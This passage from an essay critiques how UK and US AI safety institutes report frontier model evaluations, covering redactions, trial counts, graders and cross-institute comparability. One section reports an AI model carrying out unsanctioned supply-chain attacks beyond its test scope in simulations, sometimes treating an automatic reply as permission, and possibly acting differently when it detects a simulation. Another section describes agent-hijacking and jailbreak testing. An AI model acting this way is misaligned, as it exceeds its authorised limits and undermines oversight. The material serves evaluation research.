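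Reports should also state whether the developer saw the text and what changed afterwards. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, and said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected their judgement in drafting and redacting. Institutes that depend on voluntary access have the same incentive, which few readers would guess from the finished text.

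The same part of the report should cover payment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment but did accept free tokens. Publicly funded institutes mostly avoid this problem, but they should still disclose free use of a model.

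### What the agreements allow evaluators to publish

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the US institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the President's AI plan, and has added Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release. Their full text doesn't appear to be public, so readers can't tell whether a company may review, delay or cut a CAISI report. CAISI could clarify this with one sentence in each report.

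More is known about the terms companies offer private evaluators. By November 2025, OpenAI let them publish without its approval after a model's release, provided they had tested the released model independently. That permission didn't cover tests of unreleased versions, where evaluators depend most on the company.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators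 from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic then described three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents and can require only narrowly defined redactions. Amodei had proposed that a company could remove commercially sensitive or legally privileged material but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable.

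Even with these limits, a report could contain little evidence, because "commercially sensitive" can cover a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much can be redacted, though Anthropic was using an older, broader right to redact anything non-public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them.

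Institutes could copy how METR handled redactions. It put a summary of them at the top of its report, with the company's reason for them, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information.

### How much weight an uncheckable score deserves

Critics of secret evaluations argue that a result is credible only if outsiders can examine the model without depending on its developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews the research behind this view and notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access. When an institute reports a score on secret questions for a model that nobody else could test at the time, the public must trust both its competence and its independence. Openness also lets outsiders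 catch honest mistakes, such as the mismatch in internet access that CAISI noticed in other evaluators' transcripts.

Defenders of secrecy reply that publication can cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that more detail about the company's progress risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Another argument for secrecy is that published test questions can contaminate a model's training data, making its score less accurate even though it is easier to check.

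Both sides have a point about whether to publish the test questions, but neither danger nor contamination is a reason to leave out confidence intervals, judge error rates or the number of trials. An institute that omits those deserves less trust, whatever subject it is testing. For other omissions, readers have to trust the institute's judgement if it decides what to leave out. If a developer decides, readers should expect the omitted evidence to be worse for the developer than the published evidence, particularly when the conclusion is reassuring.

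Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a public report can leave out uncertainty without stating anything false. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned of the difference because an outsider had read both versions.

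### Sealed records and other middle courses

A government report could have a second reader too. Institutes have exchanged results before. In 2024 the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the US institute under an agreement between them, MeriTalk reported. ISED names the Network's members as suitable recipients of jailbreak results. A fuller check with sealed records could work like this:

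1. The first institute publishes its report with a hash of the test items, transcripts and grading code.
2. It sends those files to a second institute under agreed security rules.
3. The second institute recomputes the hash to confirm that it has the files behind the report.
4. It regrades a random sample of trials, and reruns some if it can get the same version of the model.
5. It publishes a short statement of what it checked and found, including any disagreement.

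Regrading even a small sample would help. If the second institute regraded 30 of the 130 successes in the hacking example and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that at most 10 of the 130 were wrong. The true score would then be at least 60%, compared with the reported 65%.

The check has weaknesses. A developer's confidentiality terms may forbid the first institute to share the files, so it would have to get permission before the test. The two institutes may also depend on the same companies for access, and a reader in China would see allied governments vouching for each other. Still, a second reviewer can disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

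*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies hand their internal tests to an outside organisation, which would run them on many companies' models, keep the questions secret and distribute the results. Using one procedure for every model would make scores easier to compare. But readers couldn't check that procedure, and the questions would still pass through the servers of each company whose model was tested.

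A format can also reduce the incentive to withhold information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by refusing to answer. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block disclosure of a review's findings but not of its purpose and dates. They recommend against letting developers block findings, since the blocked findings are likely to be adverse. If an institute has to accept such a clause to get access, it should keep a public list of all its tests, including those without a report, so that readers can see how many results are missing and for which companies.

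## How published institute reports differ

Secrecy explains only some of the gaps in published reports. Institutes also leave out facts that would not help an attacker, such as the number of trials. The US and UK institutes tend to leave out different facts.

CAISI's published reports on single models mostly cover Chinese models, while AISI's mostly cover American ones, which AISI often tests before release with the developer's help. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and in November it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

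The institutes have also worked together. NIST lists two joint tests from late 2024, both of unreleased models. In July 2026 the institutes published a joint report on Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model.

### Four reports against one list

The table below scores four documents from 2026 against the items in a good report:

- AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a blog post from April
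- the web page on DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI released in May
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report from July
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a web page from later that month

"Stated" means that a reader needs little or no further information, and "partly" means that an important piece is missing. As in STREAM, only information in the document itself counts, so a link to another paper gets no credit.

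| Item | Mythos Preview (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Kimi K3 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly: name and announcement date, no checkpoint | Partly: name and month of test, no precision | Stated: weights from Hugging Face, run at 8-bit precision | Partly: name and release date, no identifier |
| Access and safeguards | Not stated | Partly: CAISI ran the model itself; nothing on the US models' safeguards | Stated: filters off for capability tests, on for security tests | Partly: US models' filters off; Kimi K3's "hosting setup" unexplained |
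| Scaffold | Not stated | Partly: Inspect's ReAct agent, no version or tools | Partly: the same agent, adapted for one benchmark, no version or tools | Not stated |
| Budgets | Stated: up to 2.5 or 50 million tokens per hacking task, 100 million per range attempt | Partly: 500,000 or 1 million "weighted tokens", with the definition in another report | Stated: the same limits with the definition; 300 messages on ExploitBench | Partly: 100 million tokens per range attempt, nothing for ExploitBench |
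| Elicitation effort | Not stated | Not stated | Partly: one prompt and its effect on mathematics scores | Not stated |
| Items and trials | Partly: 5 or 10 runs, but no number of hacking tasks | Partly: 285 hacking tasks, no other counts | Partly: item counts for six of nine capability benchmarks, no trials per item | Partly: 41 tasks and 10 range attempts, no trials per task |
| Interval and its type | Partly: lowest and highest run on the range, nothing on other scores | Partly: 95% intervals for overall scores only | Stated: standard errors for benchmarks, 95% intervals for overall scores | Partly: 95% intervals, but none for the range |
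| Grader and its validation | Partly: hidden flags to retrieve; nothing on how AISI checked range steps | Not stated | Partly: "model graders", no names or error rates | Not stated |
| Transcript review | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Withheld items | Not stated | Stated: two non-public benchmarks, by name | Stated: each benchmark marked public or private | Partly: "public and private benchmarks", only one of them labelled |
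| Comparison models | Stated: eight on the range, with run counts for each | Stated: three, with reasoning levels | Stated: four in the capability tests | Partly: GLM-5.2 by name, but an average over unnamed US models on the range |

CAISI fully stated six of the eleven items in its GLM-5.2 report and two on its DeepSeek V4 Pro page. AISI stated two in its Mythos Preview post, and the institutes stated none in their joint Kimi K3 assessment. The scores involve some judgement, so a difference of one item means little.

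Every report from both institutes gives at least partial information on budgets and comparison models. AISI also says what its cyber ranges lack. In its Mythos Preview post, it warns that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. CAISI describes its technical set-up in more detail but gives fewer warnings about what a score means outside the test.

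Neither institute mentions transcript review in any of the four documents, although both review transcripts. They probably did the reviews and left them out of the write-ups, but a reader of the GLM-5.2 report can't tell whether any of the successes came from cheating.

The documents have two other omissions that the table doesn't cover. None of them discloses conflicts of interest, which Canada's ISED wants in every report. CAISI also changes its reports without listing the changes. It updated its DeepSeek V4 Pro page the day after the page's release and its Kimi K3 page three weeks after release. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after its cover date. A reader with an early copy of any of these reports wouldn't know whether the scores had changed.

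### Serving and safeguards

CAISI runs Chinese models itself, so it can describe the setup. It downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It chose a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service or another host could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

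To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced the developer's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it used only GPQA-Diamond. The Network recommends this comparison, which would catch a general loss of quality. But both tests consist of self-contained questions, so the check might miss faults that appear only in long agent runs, such as malformed tool calls.

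The GLM-5.2 report also has the clearest statement on safeguards. CAISI distinguishes *system-level safeguards*, such as filters outside the model, from *model-level safeguards*, the refusals that the developer trained into the model. For the capability tests, it switched off the system-level safeguards of the US models and left the model-level ones on for every model. For the security tests, it used the public versions of the US models. CAISI states that the capability and security scores therefore describe different conditions.

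Neither AISI in April nor CAISI in its May page on DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned safeguards, even though CAISI compared that model with three American ones. Refusals could have lowered the American models' scores on hacking tasks, in which case the true gap between DeepSeek and the American models would be wider than CAISI reported. From July onwards, both institutes state whether safeguards were engaged. AISI does so in the abstract of its December report on the Zero Energy range, adding that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

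The institutes couldn't follow CAISI's usual procedure for Kimi K3. They published on 23 July, and Moonshot had promised the model's weights by 27 July. They ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but don't say who hosted the model. If they used Moonshot's own service, any filters Moonshot applied could have affected the results, including the finding that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

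### Trials and uncertainty in CAISI's scores

CAISI doesn't state how many times it ran each item, but it seems to have given each model one attempt at each of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. The four measured scores in the GLM-5.2 report (39.3%, 65.6%, 48.4% and 70.5%) correspond to 112, 187, 138 and 201 successes out of 285. The standard errors, between 2.7 and 3.0 points, also match those for 285 independent results.

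CAISI's mathematics scores can't come from single attempts, because GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on PUMaC 2024, and one attempt at each of the 55 problems could give 94.5% or 96.4% but nothing in between. Four attempts at each problem would make 220 trials, and 210 successes would give 95.5% with a standard error of √(0.955 × 0.045/220), or 1.4 points, which matches CAISI's figure. CAISI appears to have treated the 220 trials as if they were 220 different problems. If a model that fails a problem once nearly always fails it again, the standard error for performance on similar problems would be about 2.8 points, twice the published one.

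ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, seems to have a larger version of the same problem. It gives the model 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 flags for each as the model gets closer to full control. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags with a standard error of 0.9 points. About 2,000 independent results would give that standard error, which would fit three attempts at 16 flags on 41 flaws (3 × 16 × 41 = 1,968). But a model that can't crash the program won't get the flags that depend on crashing it, so the flags aren't independent and the true uncertainty is almost certainly larger.

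Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, nearly 3 points higher than before. The rise looks like a real difference given the published standard error, though nobody had changed the model. It could come from chance, a different limit on the run or a different way of counting flags. The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't give the limit or number of attempts for ExploitBench or mention the earlier score, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

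Other details of CAISI's presentation could also mislead:

- In May, the figure after "±" was a 95% interval, as in DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score of 800 ± 28. In the results table of the July report it appears to be a standard error, which is about half as wide. The table itself doesn't label it, though the charts do.
- GPT-5.5 has a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. For 30 problems tried once, Wilson's formula would put the lower end at 89%.
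- In May, CAISI described its SWE-Bench Verified scores as the percentage of tasks solved. In July it described them as the percentage of test cases passed. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't change, so one description is presumably wrong. The figures fit whole tasks.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges is an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the challenges and filled in the rest from a statistical model. It marked the figure clearly in both documents, but didn't say how many challenges it ran.

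AISI gives more information about trials and less about uncertainty. Under its charts, it lists how many times it ran each model and up to what limit. On The Last Ones, its 32-step range, three models had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, while three others had 15 runs up to 10 million and only 5 beyond that. AISI marked where on the chart the number of runs falls and shaded the area between each model's lowest and highest runs. That area tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs, while a confidence interval tends to narrow, so a wide band doesn't necessarily mean that AISI knows less about a model.

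### Graders, prompts and selection

In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used LLM judges for FrontierScience, a science benchmark, and for its safeguards tests. It calls them "model graders" but doesn't name them or give their error rates. Error rates would be most useful for the safeguards tests. The cyber test had only 30 malicious requests, so each one is worth more than 3 points and a few wrong verdicts could noticeably change a model's score. CAISI doesn't give the number of biology questions. It says the biology test measures whether the model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct, so a model could score as unsafe by giving detailed but incorrect answers.

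CAISI tested for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads, by trying 31 public attacks on each model. It picked the best attack for each case on one set of scenarios and scored it on another, the same precaution as tuning prompts on separate items. For the malicious requests, it chose the best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model but doesn't mention a separate set. If it chose and scored the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, luck would make every model look somewhat easier to jailbreak.

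The only account of elicitation in the four documents concerns a prompt. Z.ai recommends a particular format for answers to mathematics questions, and CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. This is useful to publish because the top models on these tests differ by less. CAISI doesn't say whether the prompt also helped the American models, or whether it tried their developers' own recommended prompts. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to the system prompt, scaffold and token budget, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

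### Headlines and the choice of comparison

CAISI summarises a model's ability in one number, with a method based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school tests. The method is much like the mixed model in NIST's AI 800-3. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI then finds the American model with a similar score and counts the months between the two models' releases.

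CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months before it. CAISI attributes the difference to having used benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, some of them non-public. This is a good reason to trust CAISI's estimate more, because a developer can choose its benchmarks after seeing the results and may have trained on public ones.

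CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them for their results. Readers can't check this because CAISI didn't publish a dated list before DeepSeek's release. One chart also weakens the claim by showing only the benchmarks on which DeepSeek lags. The full table includes three mathematics tests on which DeepSeek scored 96% or 97%, matching the American models or coming within a few points of them.

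The lag depends on the domain. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI gave no uncertainty interval for either lag. The overall estimate used 15 benchmarks and the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro used 16, so scores in the two reports may not be on quite the same scale.

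Cost comparisons depend even more on the model chosen for comparison. In September 2025, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks. CAISI explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that performed significantly worse or charged significantly more per token. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the result leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a buyer would also have to pay.

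### AISI's later reports

AISI's follow-up of May 2026 filled the biggest gap in its April post, which hadn't stated the checkpoint tested. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint" completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 in April. It also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned in April that this failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and the May result supported that warning. The results on The Last Ones alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better, since a rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 could be chance.

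According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report came out between the two estimates. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called it the most robust public evidence from a government body so far on how quickly AI is advancing. She may well be right, but a trend estimate can go out of date in three months, so anyone who quotes one needs its date as well as the token budget behind it.

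AISI's September report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), measured what the model tends to do, while the other reports measured capabilities. AISI asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation and watched whether it attacked targets outside the test. A *supply-chain attack* plants harmful code in software that other people will install. AISI used Petri, a tool in which LLMs simulate the entire environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

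Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these rates.

In a test like this, the instructions matter more than the token budget. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked outside targets. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to only one wording of the rules, and reporting it without that wording would exaggerate how often the model violates a clear instruction.

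The automated replies may also have affected the result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received a standard message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The two older models never asked. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI does draw on its review of the transcripts when it judges that the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

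AISI's December report on Zero Energy describes its test environment in the most detail. Help Net Security lists the report's caveats, including several that only a specialist would think to ask about. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly inside a simulated network. The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies keep. The model only had to recover one administrator's password hash. Some of these choices made the range easier than a real network, though the lack of old equipment probably made it harder.

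AISI also says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could each improve the results, so any error is likely to be an underestimate. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum capabilities. The figures for the two models differ only in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, nearly three times the duration and about two and a half times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

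### Short and long versions

The short documents disclose less, as the table shows, but they point to other publications for some of the missing details. CAISI's page on DeepSeek V4 Pro cites the institute's September 2025 report for the definition of weighted tokens and the descriptions of most benchmarks. AISI's Mythos Preview post links to a paper for details of the range. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 refers to "prior published reports" for the statistical method. A specialist can follow these references, but the method may have changed since the older report.

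News announcements give even less detail. NIST's announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation doesn't mention that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the companies' services. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* does, and this matters because DeepSeek might have had filters on its own service. The figures also differ. NIST's announcement says DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models, while TechRepublic gives 95 to 100% and 5 to 12%. The figures probably describe different models or kinds of request within the same evaluation, but neither page has enough detail to confirm this.

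A longer report isn't necessarily more complete. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 doesn't give the number of trials per task in its capability tests, while AISI gives the number of runs for every model in the captions of a blog post. This takes AISI three lines of text, and CAISI could do the same without writing a longer report.

### Two cyber scores for Mythos Preview

Both institutes tested Claude Mythos Preview on *capture-the-flag* tasks, the kind of test in the hacking example. AISI reported 73% and CAISI 65.6%. A reader might conclude that the institutes roughly agree, or that the British scaffold is slightly better. The figures support neither conclusion:

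| Condition | AISI, April 2026 | CAISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Expert-level tasks from AISI's own collection, number not stated | 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University |
| Runs | Five | Apparently one per challenge |
| Limit | 50 million tokens | 1 million weighted tokens |
| Checkpoint | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Not stated | System-level off, model-level on |
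| Scaffold | Not stated | Inspect's ReAct agent |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | Standard error of 2.8 points |

The difference in tasks alone would prevent a comparison. Nobody has published how hard AISI's expert tasks are relative to CAISI's challenges, so 73% on AISI's tasks could represent more or less skill than 65.6% on CAISI's. CAISI's benchmark is also public, so a model may have seen solutions to some of its challenges in training.

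The practical gap between the two token limits is much smaller than the fiftyfold difference in the published figures, because the institutes appear to count tokens differently. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full, each token it reads for the first time at 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, at another 2%. A run that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new, has a weighted total of 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 930,000, which is just under CAISI's limit. AISI appears to use a plain count, which would put the same run at 20.3 million tokens, about two-fifths of AISI's limit. AISI's budget is therefore probably two or three times as generous for a run like this. The ratio would be higher for a model that writes a lot and rereads little.

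The checkpoint could matter as much as any of these, and CAISI doesn't say which one it had in July.

The institutes' results on The Last Ones are much easier to compare. The April post and the Kimi K3 assessment both give averages over 10 attempts on the same 32-step range, with the same limit of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Average step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest US models in July | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |
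| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 22 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI |

On this evidence, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Some doubt remains because neither document names the scaffold, and because AISI counted steps completed while the joint assessment counts the step reached, so the two counts might differ by one. The average is more informative than the number of full successes, because Kimi K3 finished the range once in 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate between 2% and 40%.

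An institute's choice of which benchmarks to publish can also decide which of two models looks stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. CAISI's scores partly support them. GPT-5.5 was about 5 points ahead of Mythos Preview on the hacking challenges, a gap that could be due to chance, but more than 16 points behind on ExploitBench.

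### Criticism of the US institute

The political framing of CAISI's reports invites doubts about them. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The technical findings don't depend on his opinion, and CAISI's later reports are more restrained. They include favorable findings about Chinese models, which CAISI would be unlikely to publish if it only wanted to disparage them. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, found it more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, and reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was good value.

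More serious criticism concerns reports that the institute hasn't published. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. According to two former officials, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics told AP that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned.

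The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers. On 24 November, about two weeks after AP's story, the centre published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which asks for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task. This answers part of the criticism, since the centre is still producing advice on how to test models, but it doesn't answer Congress's question about results. The GLM-5.2 assessment from July remained the only news item on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page.

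## Making results from two institutes comparable

AISI's and CAISI's cyber scores for Mythos Preview are not comparable because the tests differed in too many ways. When institutes tested the same model on the same tasks in joint exercises, their scores still differed, once by 23 points, and the institutes found the cause in some cases.

### Joint tests of the same model

#### The pilot of 2024

In the Network's pilot in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on two public benchmarks. Each institute chose and recorded its own settings. The benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to compare methods.

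On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore got 89.9% and the US 96.4%. After the institutes shared code and output logs, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how each institute's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it allowed. Correcting for both raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

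The UK's score stayed at 94.8%. The published table gives ±0.6 for the UK and ±0.5 for the US without saying what these ranges represent. They match the standard errors for one attempt at each of the test's 1,319 problems, which would make the remaining gap borderline evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.04). If they were 95% intervals, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Here the institutes deliberately used different prompts:

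| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The US had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was more than 9 points above the UK's, though neither institute had made a mistake. A reader who saw only the two scores could have thought they came from different models. The participants suggested agreeing on methods before a test, for example through preregistration, and found it useful to report the spread of scores across prompts.

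#### The multilingual test

For their next exercise, published in February 2025, the members divided the work differently. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on safety questions in ten languages. An LLM judge graded the answers, and staff of the other institutes checked them in languages they knew well. The UK ran hacking tasks on Mistral Large, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages. Because the members had agreed on the prompts for these tasks beforehand, the analysis took less time, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

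The main disagreements were now about grading. The judge's results looked similar across languages until people reviewed them and found discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi. The guidelines also left the human graders room for interpretation, even though the members had discussed them at length. The members concluded that rubrics should be more detailed and that institutes should agree on them in advance. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has annexes with the evaluation criteria and annotation guidelines, which another institute would need to grade the same way.

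When one institute runs nearly everything, the results are consistent, but they can't show whether a second institute would have got the same scores. Australia and Japan partly tested this by rerunning the Mandarin and Japanese questions on their own systems.

#### The agent test of 2025

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and data leakage, and the UK led tests of hacking. The US isn't among the named participants, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the three members that ran the hacking tests were the AI Office, the UK and Australia.

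*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate. Raising the temperature lowered the success rate for one of the two models, probably because the other model had additional settings (top-p and top-k) that restrict which pieces of text it can choose. Two institutes that matched only the temperature would therefore not have matched the amount of randomness.

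Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model got worse at higher temperatures. In their analysis, Model E got worse and Model F hardly changed, but in their key findings it is the reverse. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the version in the key findings. The report anonymizes the models, so an outsider can't rerun the test to settle the question.

In the fraud and leakage tests, two LLM judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks. The participants concluded that LLM judges can't yet reliably replace people in grading agents' transcripts. For the hacking tests, they concluded that evaluators should always report the number of samples and confidence intervals.

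#### Singapore and South Korea in 2026

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test of reproducibility, in which the Singapore and South Korean institutes jointly tested three agents on office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing confidential notes to outsiders. Each institute wrote six tasks. Both used the same tasks, agents, LLM judge and grading criteria, but each built its own pipeline, the software that runs the test. A run counted as a full success if the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

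| Tasks | Agent | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are close. The exception is agent B on Singapore's tasks, which it completed in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02 for that gap, but with six pairs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

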